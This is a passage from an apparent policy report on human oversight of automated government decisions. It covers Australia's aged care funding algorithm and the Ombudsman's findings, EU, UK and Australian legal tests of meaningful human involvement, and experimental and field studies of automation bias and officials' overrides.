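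Pugh's percentages show that approval rates differed, but not necessarily that similar people got different packages, because some places have frailer populations. Differences in frailty seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 25% to 60%, though, so the old system probably had the fault he described.

The new system only partly fixes this. The algorithm gives the same funding for the same answers, but people still supply the answers. Two assessors can visit the same woman, and one may record that she washes without help while the other notices that she has stopped using the shower. The algorithm will then calculate her funding from different answers depending on who visited. The system also removes the chance to correct the result when the answers are right but the formula handles an unusual combination of them badly.

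Assessors can still change the answers they enter. An assessor who is sure that someone needs level 5, but sees the tool produce level 3, may be tempted to go back and overstate the person's needs. If assessors could openly override the result and give a written reason, the department could compare overrides across assessors. Changed answers leave false data, which the department may later use to refine the algorithm.

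The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the tool's purpose was consistency, but argues that it also rations care and limits spending. Both can be true. A government is entitled to ration a limited budget, and when assessors could depart from the tool's result, each departure gave them a small part of the rationing decision.

#### What the reviews found

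An older person can ask the department to review a classification within 28 days. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
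| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |
| **Finalised** | **606** |

Reviewers decided 224 requests on the merits and changed the outcome in 132 of them, which is 59% of those decided and 22% of all requests finalised. The 59% figure better indicates what happens to someone who persists, but it can't be used to estimate how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case. Fewer than 1 in 100 people asked for one, assuming assessments continued at the previous year's pace. The 215 withdrawals could include people who got what they needed through a new assessment and people who gave up.

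The figures also do not separate mistakes in the formula from mistakes in the answers. The department's reviewers must follow the Rules too, so many of the changes presumably came from correcting what an assessor had recorded. If so, the review results reflect the quality of assessments more than the quality of the algorithm, and a person whose answers were correct but whose result was unsuitable would have had little to gain from asking for a review.

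#### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, announced an investigation of automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. In his report of 26 October 2026, Anderson made ten recommendations and concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

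The main findings in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) are that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers became results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, the other on having a body to audit them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

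The department had pointed to its 2023 trial and 200,000 later assessments. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's account, adds that the department had given the impression that they covered the current version. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Anderson doubted that the department, even now, understood important parts of the rules it had drawn up.

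The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or count how often they were wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account, describes one complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, to whom the system assigned a wait of ten or eleven months despite her considerable needs. One complaint cannot show how common such results are, but in June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases.

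Anderson recommended changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which in Australian government usage does not commit it to act, and pointed to an escalation process that lets assessors refer complex cases to the department. On 16 October the government had already announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

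In November a Senate committee called in an interim report for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment. The opposition had already introduced a bill to restore the override. Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry by a year.

The committee and the government disagree mainly about when a person may step in. The government allows this only in exceptional cases, after the algorithm has produced a result. Letting assessors override the algorithm during the assessment would also help people who don't complain, and most people didn't. The government can reply that this would give every assessor the power that produced the old disparities. The independent review could test this by allowing overrides in a few regions, requiring assessors to give reasons, and comparing the spread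 of results with the rest of the country.

### Who takes the blame

Senators tried to find out who had removed the override. Pugh told them the decision was "made by government", through the normal budget process. He could not say when officials had first briefed the government on using an algorithm. Most of the names in the emails the department released are blacked out.

So many people contribute to a government decision that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Thompson would hold each person responsible who helped cause the result and could have known and acted otherwise, and would not reduce anyone's share because there are many such people. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming the organisation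 as a whole, which excuses everyone in it.

The Australian case fits the diagnosis well. Parliament passed the Aged Care Act in 2024 with votes from both main parties, ministers settled the budget, officials prepared the Rules, consultants helped with the tool and a policy team wrote the manual. Each group can truthfully point to another. Thompson's remedy is harder to apply, because it depends on finding out what particular people knew. Someone in the department received Taylor Fry's advice to run the system at first without letting it affect funding. The public does not know whether that person passed the advice on to the ministers who removed the override, which is the sort of fact that would settle responsibility.

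The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public attention focused on the operators or pilots, although the design of the controls and the automation had also contributed.

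The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department forbade aged care assessors to correct the algorithm and then blamed them when it went wrong. Pugh put it more mildly, telling senators that the tool is only as strong as the information entered into it. That is a fair point about any tool, but it is a weaker defence here because Anderson found that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

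In public, however, the Ombudsman, the Senate committee and the press blamed the department and the government rather than the assessors. Elish's idea therefore describes the department's defence better than the outcome. The assessors may have escaped blame because they and advocacy groups had objected for months, and because anyone could read the written instruction not to override. If the software had removed the option without telling them, as ICE's did, assessors would have found it harder to prove that the decision was not theirs.

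The assessor still has to visit the older person at home and explain a result that neither of them can change. The older person has few ways to hold anyone else to account for it. The Inspector-General points out that the Act's Statement of Rights imposes obligations only on care providers, although the royal commission that proposed it meant it to bind the government too. If a provider ignores an older woman's wishes, she can complain that it breached her rights under the statement, but the statement places no such duty on the department whose algorithm set her funding.

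## What the law counts as human review

A human took part in every aged care assessment in Australia, but assessors cannot change the result. In many countries, the affected person's legal protections depend on what the human involved could have done.

*Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local authorities, describes two roles for human review in data protection law. If a person is involved before a decision takes effect, the special rules for automated decisions may not apply. When software has decided alone, human review is one of the protections those rules provide. An agency therefore has a reason to put an official at the end of an automated process, because it owes the affected person less if the law counts the official's involvement.

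### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so people do not have to object first. Such decisions are banned unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the last exception, so a legislature has to act before an agency can fully automate these decisions.

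Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an agency merely has an official click a button after each result. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report's summary of the official advice, reviewers have to check the system's recommendation and must not apply it "routinely".

The Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked how the company had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret. It also argued that only lenders made decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The German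 court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would have owed her nothing under Article 22.

Public agencies buy scores too. Suppose a company scores housing claims for Rosa's agency, and officials refuse 96 of every 100 claims that score above 0.9. Under the Court's reasoning, the score itself could count as the decision, even though an official signs each refusal. But the Court did not say how to measure whether officials draw "strongly" on a score. Officials who read each file and agree with the score because it is usually right could have the same agreement rate as officials who never open the file.

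The ruling is also harder to apply when the agency calculates the score itself, because the score and the decision then come from the same organisation and there is no gap between two organisations to close. A court would probably return to the older question of whether the official had any real influence on the decision.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data.

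The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox. The article describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation no longer needs consent, a contract or a specific law before it automates an important decision. Instead, it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

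This freedom is more limited for welfare agencies because the old kind of restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Decisions about disability benefits can hardly avoid using such data. Without the person's explicit consent, a public body generally needs a law that requires or authorises the decision, as well as a substantial public interest.

The Act sets different tests for different parts of the state. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. A system with an override button that nobody uses would apparently pass that test, but it would not pass the one for a benefits office. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether a particular arrangement involves a human meaningfully. Parliament must approve the regulations, but a government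 could still use this power to settle a dispute about its own systems in its own favour.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives a draft interpretation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this draft, an official's involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) counts only if the official considers the relevant data, understands the system's logic and limits, and has the authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough, because every decision needs this involvement and nobody looks at the cases outside the sample. Designing the software or only entering data does not count either. By this standard, Australia's aged care assessors would not count.

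The human must also review the case before the decision is made. Rosa's agency stops her allowance on the day the flag appears, before Tomas opens her file. Under the British draft, he has no part in that decision, however carefully he reads the file. His review could only count as the human intervention that the law provides for after an automated decision.

One passage in the draft could exclude many government systems. The ICO does not regard software that applies a rule set by a human as making a decision, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. Its benefits example involves profiling, so an agency could argue that software applying a fixed formula, such as Robodebt's income averaging, makes no decision and the four safeguards do not apply. The argument is weak, since the draft also lists refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effect, but the final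 version should rule it out. By contrast, the European guidelines of 2018 treat a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an automated decision.

That final version is late. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the regulator had indicated it would publish in summer 2026, and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, was not expected to take effect until 2027. In September the regulator became the Information Commission, whose November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming.

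### Article 14 and the unbiased overseer

Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement concern what a person did in a particular decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns how suppliers design high-risk systems, whether or not an official has the final say. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

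The people overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when contrary evidence is available. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), question whether Article 14's approach to automation bias can work. It puts the duty on the supplier, who does not control caseloads or supervisors, and it requires only awareness of the bias, which is also difficult to enforce. If Tomas wrongly upholds a flag, the file will often look the same whether he trusted the software too much or weighed the evidence and made an ordinary mistake.

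In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight they require, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works, and then to submit the whole plan to democratic review.

The law does not have to establish what an official was thinking, though. When a judge may be biased, English courts ask whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias in the circumstances. A court could similarly ask whether an official with 300 files a day, and a supervisor who queries every disagreement with the software, was likely to review anything. This test would require working conditions that make independent judgement possible, which a legislature can reasonably demand. It would not guarantee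 good judgement, and the evidence Green calls for would still be needed to show whether the conditions were sufficient.

### Evaluative determinations in Australia

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. On 19 August 2026 Parliament passed a bill that, among many other changes, lets computers make decisions under the scheme, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The law, now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026, allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to have software make "evaluative determinations", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

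The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the procedure as a decision tree, which is narrower than letting a machine use its judgement. The chief executive must first publish a list of circumstances that a computer can check objectively, stating whether each always leads to a yes or a no. Any other case goes to a human. For example, the law requires the agency to be "satisfied" that a claim arrived in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but a computer can check whether the claim was on time by comparing two dates.

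The power currently covers four sections of the disability scheme's main Act, mostly about paying claims. The agency handles over 660,000 claims a day. The minister can add other sections through an instrument that Parliament can disallow.

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised computers to make discretionary decisions. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, they objected that Parliament cannot disallow the chief executive's procedure, and that the minister need only consider it "appropriate" to extend automation to other judgements. German law is stricter. Since 2017 its general rules on administrative procedure have allowed fully automated decisions only where legislation permits them and the agency has no discretion or room for judgement.

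Brennan and colleagues also criticised the arrangements for correcting mistakes. Only the chief executive can substitute a new decision for the computer's, and cannot delegate that power, so other staff who notice a mistake cannot use it to fix the error. The department presents this arrangement as the highest level of accountability. If the software got one claim in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have 66 corrections to consider every day. People keep any ordinary rights of review the Act gives them.

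The new law contains no test of meaningful human involvement. According to the department, software that only helps an official decide generally needs no authorisation from Parliament. The duty to tell people that a computer acted applies when the software takes the action, so an agency could avoid that duty by having an official sign the decision.

Under a model for disability support plans reported in late 2025, staff would interview the disabled person using a tool called I-CAN. They could not amend the plan it generated, only request another assessment with different answers. An agency spokesperson said this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that a human makes a process less automated only if they have real power over the outcome. The government plans to start moving people to the new plans from April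 2027 and has not decided how much of the process to automate.

The Attorney-General is leading work on a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The department consulted on it in late 2024, but Brennan and colleagues found that it had published no report or recommendations by May 2026. Defining human involvement would be one of the most useful things the framework could do, because each new statute can currently leave the term undefined.

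### Four arrangements

Suppose an agency uses software to help decide on housing allowances. In the Australian column, the agency runs disability payments instead, and the software acts under a section that the new law covers.

| Arrangement | EU Article 22 | UK 2025 Act | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Australian disability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official approves 200 refusals with one click | Automated | Automated | Unclear | Unclear |
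| An official reads each file and may override | Human, unless the score nearly always prevails | Human, if trained and free to disagree | Probably satisfied | Human |
| Software selects cases for investigation | Depends on what a flag does | Depends on what a flag does | Depends on whether the system is high-risk | Unclear |
| Software drafts the letter after an official decides | Human | Human | Probably does not apply | Human |

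When an official approves 200 refusals with one click, the approval is most clearly not human review under data protection law, because nobody has looked at any of the 200 people. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is less helpful, because the supplier may have met its duty by providing an override button and a warning about automation bias, even if the agency gives the official no time to use either. The agency might then be in breach of Article 26, which requires the official to have the authority and support to intervene. In Australia, the click could make all 200 refusals human decisions, because the law doesn't specify how much attention an official must give a decision before signing it.

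Every legislature has in mind an official who reads the file. It is less clear whether review counts when officials read everything but almost never disagree with the system. British law takes into account how much a decision relies on profiling, so a refusal based mostly on an opaque score needs a more critical reviewer than one based on a missing payslip. None of the four laws sets a minimum reading time or an expected rate of disagreement.

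When software selects cases for checking, whether the law applies depends more on the consequences of the flag than on the software. If payments continue and the claimant only has to confirm an address, the effect is probably too slight for Article 22 or the British Act to apply. If the flag stops the payments, the effect is plainly significant and no human has yet intervened. The ICO's draft gives a comparable example, an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud. Neither the European nor the British text settles the cases in between, such as a claimant who has to spend two weeks finding bank statements under threat of suspension.

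If an official decides a case before software drafts the letter, the software is doing clerical work. If the draft arrives first, with an outcome and reasons already in it, the official is reviewing a recommendation, and the agency should apply the tests for the second row.

None of these tests covers the risk that a letter will announce a decision nobody made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court considered a letter that a tax officer had generated from a computer template. The letter appeared to tell a taxpayer that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office later claimed the interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to waive it, because no officer had gone through the mental process of deciding. An agency that lets software draft its letters should have the official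 record the outcome before the draft appears, so that a reviewer can compare the two.

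## What officials do with a machine's advice

Laws on human review depend on officials who can recognise a bad recommendation and will depart from it. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied how often people do this, some by giving them invented cases and some by watching officials at work.

The main concerns are two habits among officials. Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice, would let a model's mistakes through. Selective adherence, or following the advice more readily when it fits one's own stereotypes, would mostly let through mistakes that hurt people whom officials already distrust.

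### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep two of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate. Half read that an algorithm had produced it, and half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so anyone who dismissed that teacher was following the score over the written assessments.

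Few participants followed the advice. The first two experiments, in early 2020, involved 1,509 members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards. Of those who thought the score came from an algorithm, 11.1% followed it, compared with 10.5% of those who thought it came from consultants. The third experiment, in February 2021, involved 1,345 civil servants. They followed the algorithm less often than the consultants, at 4.8% compared with 8.6%.

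These results make it unlikely that people in this setting deferred much more to a machine than to a human expert. They are a mild test of automation bias, though, because the contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score, whereas Tomas would have to open another screen or telephone Rosa's bakery to find it. The experiments also had no group that decided without a score, so they do not show whether the score made decisions better or worse.

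Some figures from real agencies look more like automation bias. Prison officials in Catalonia use the RisCanvi software to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with the software 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials may well be approving ratings they should question. But if most prisoners get a low rating that nobody would dispute, careful officials would also agree with the software nearly all the time.

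Agudo and colleagues suspected that the order of events matters, since officials usually see the software's assessment before forming their own. They recruited 150 people online and gave them criminal cases with witness statements and an estimate of guilt from an invented AI system. In one case out of three, the estimate contradicted the statements. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the estimate, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the estimate first.

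Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first were then shown the wrong estimate and had to confirm or change their judgment. At that step, 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The wrong estimate made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted it, 67 settled for a "medium" probability of guilt and 58 gave the right answer.

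Seeing the AI's estimate first helped when the estimate was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that people judged the cases where the AI's estimate was misleading better before they had seen it. The participants were not officials and the defendants were not real, but bad advice affected the participants' judgments even though they had the contrary evidence in front of them.

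### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. In their second experiment, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one.

The result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts differences in the expected direction alone. The gap also came mostly from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% against 10.6%. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that people more readily hold a poor rating against a minority teacher, but very little that an algorithm makes this worse.

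Civil servants in the third experiment did the opposite, dismissing the low-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had the Dutch one. A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used a risk model that took account of nationality and wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal in their answers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible. Officials may also have given the answer that looked best in a survey run by a government-owned body. The experiment cannot show whether they would have done the same with a real file, or would still do so five years later.

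Professionals outside government showed a different pattern. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 personnel and banking staff in Germany and Italy. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the staff earned more if they chose well.

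About a third of the staff decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both groups that saw grades which kind of model produced them, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The staff followed the two models equally often, but did not follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change who got the job or loan. Staff who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the advantage for women but not the advantage for Germans, and the discriminatory model produced a bias against women. The staff's stated preferences influenced their choices as much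 with a model as without one.

Participants gave some weight to both the discriminatory AI and the fair one and added their own preferences, so the human check removed neither source of bias. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Personnel and banking staff may differ from welfare officers, but in later interviews 13 of the participants described pressures that welfare officers would probably recognise. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

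Kentucky gave its judges a recommended default for bail based on a risk score. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The judges' discretion increased the racial gap in detention before trial.

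### Corrections in the wrong places

Even an unprejudiced reviewer can make a model's output worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to use profiles of American high school pupils to predict each pupil's rank in a national mathematics test. Participants chose to receive a prediction from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the prediction unchanged, while others could adjust it.

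Participants who could adjust the model's predictions did so 63% of the time, so they were not just rubber-stamping them. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not make adjustments. Those who could adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of the model's predictions and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the least accurate ones.

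The differences are small, and the experiment's design explains much of them. Participants had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model and received no feedback on their performance. Large errors usually occur because the pupil is unusual in a way the profile does not show, as with a gifted mathematician who has poor prospects on paper, so participants could not have known which predictions to correct. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to improve a model's output when they have no extra information, but it is weaker evidence about officials who can telephone the claimant.

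In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who overruled an algorithm's bail recommendations. Although the judges had information the algorithm lacked, most of them seem to have done worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. A minority did better, which an average across all judges would have hidden. Economists therefore cite the study as evidence both of questionable overrides and of experts correcting an algorithm's faults.

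### Child protection in Pennsylvania and Colorado

The most encouraging results come from American child protection agencies. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool were less likely to follow its score when it misestimated the risk, even when overriding the score required a supervisor's approval. In a later study of Allegheny County, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that workers reduced the gap to 9%. Lee and colleagues summarise both studies.

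The workers could correct the tool, but children might have been just as well off without it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Workers could see a similar score for some families, chosen at random, but not for others.

Teams of about five people met each weekday morning. Someone read the new allegation aloud, another member usually looked up the score, and the team talked until it reached a unanimous decision. Teams investigated about 30% of reports. The model that produced the score used past records, mostly of the family's earlier contact with child protection, and did not use the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

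Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Without the score, there were about 166 injury admissions per 1,000 children during the follow-up, and with it about 34 fewer, a fall of 21%. Chance could explain the fall, because a difference that large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the score had no effect. The plausible range runs from 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 to 3 more. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, and chance alone would produce such a result just under 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the way of combining them.

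Evidence from software outages supports the finding. The software was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children whose teams should have seen the score, and those children fared about as well as the ones whose teams were never meant to see it.

The evidence on group disparities is weaker. When teams had no score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than others, and so did Black children, though that finding is less certain. With the score, the gaps shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their data. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, while teams without it investigated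 them far more often. The sample included only 170 Black children, so this finding needs repeating elsewhere.

Workers investigated the same share of reports as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so obeying the software does not explain these results. They became better at picking out the children who would later come to harm. Their notes suggest that they talked more about family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from digging through the family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

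In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied similar meetings more closely in Douglas County, also in Colorado, soon after it introduced a similar tool. They transcribed video recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Only some of the teams had access to the score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely disregarded the ones in between. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the software relied too much on old records or did not know the circumstances. The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score, and they found no opposition to the software on principle.

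Eiermann and colleagues conclude that such a tool has a limited effect because officials tend to discount scores they disagree with. Workers in the other county also rarely moved towards the score, yet injuries there fell by 21%. The studies are compatible if the score mainly changes what a team discusses. A transcript is much more likely to show a team changing its mind because of a high score than asking a better question because it had already dealt with the family's history.

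The gains in the larger trial may also be partly due to chance, since several of its main results fall just above or below the usual threshold for statistical significance. A separate randomised trial of the Douglas County tool did not resolve this, because the pandemic disrupted it and it had too few cases to detect effects on children. A second trial as large as Grimon and Mills's, with a single measure of harm fixed in advance, would help more than further argument about the first.

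### When an official improves on the software

One explanation for these mixed results is that review helps when an official knows something the model does not and has reason to use it, and does harm when the official adds only noise or prejudice. In an invented example, the software in Rosa's agency flags 1,000 claims, half from citizens and half from foreign nationals, and 21% of the flags in each half are right. Three officials each clear 300 of the flagged claims. The first clears claims at random, and the second clears only citizens' claims. The third checks when employers filed their payroll and clears 290 claims that are correct and 10 that are not, split evenly between the two groups.

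| How the official chooses | Errors still under review | Correct claims still under review | Precision | Foreign nationals' share of remaining flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 147 | 553 | 21% | 50% |
| Clears citizens only | 147 | 553 | 21% | 71% |
| Checks payroll dates | 200 | 500 | 29% | 50% |

All three officials override the software 30% of the time. Only the official who checks payroll improves the agency's decisions. The official who clears citizens makes the decisions less fair without changing their accuracy.

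Most of the studies fit this explanation. The Zurich students had no extra knowledge and added noise. The Colorado teams had just heard an allegation that the model could not use, and they made better choices. Their gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure, as the explanation predicts. HMRC's 2024 pilot also fits, because its experienced staff had payroll records that the matching software lacked.

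Extra knowledge does not ensure good overrides. Kentucky's judges presumably knew things about defendants that the score left out, yet their overrides widened a racial gap. Participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiment had witness statements that contradicted the AI, and many lost confidence in the statements. Extra knowledge is also an easy explanation to apply after the fact, because anyone can attribute a good override to knowledge and a bad one to noise. A proper test would show all officials the same scores, give a random subset the rest of the file, and compare their corrections.

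Officials may also know that a recommendation is wrong and still have little freedom to override it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as limited, because each one uses up scarce places and a supervisor's patience. Suppose a caseworker can make one more exception in the next two weeks. She should use it this week only if it does more good than she can expect from saving it. If there is an even chance of a suitable case next week, with an average benefit of 40 points, the expected benefit of waiting is 20 points. A case worth 15 points this week will therefore go uncorrected, even though she knows the recommendation is wrong.

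Records from homelessness services in St. Louis partly fit this model. Caseworkers there assign households to emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which is scarcer. They made more exceptions in favour of a service when people had recently moved out of it, freeing places. Exceptions also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers inferred the usual rule from past assignments, so the exceptions were not departures from advice that caseworkers had seen. The model still gives another reason for caution with a figure like Catalonia's 3.2%, because some officials who accept the software's advice may be saving their objections for a worse case.

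Officials may also override a machine's advice for good reasons unrelated to prediction. Judges in Virginia gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores, according to a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that Lee and colleagues summarise. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think youth makes the crime less blameworthy. A comparison of accuracy alone would count the lighter sentence as a mistake.

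In other settings the score hardly affects the decision. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two equally accurate models that disagreed about more than 70% of the applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and references to read, and their decisions protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models. If one model had been much better, giving its score so little weight would have denied applicants the benefit. Nobody can say whether the officers decided well, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

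### Whether oversight rules give bad tools cover

Green drew a harsher conclusion from the evidence available in 2022, that oversight policies fail to protect people and also do harm. They reassure the public that a faulty tool is safe because a human makes the final decision, and they shift blame from the leaders who bought it to the official who used it.

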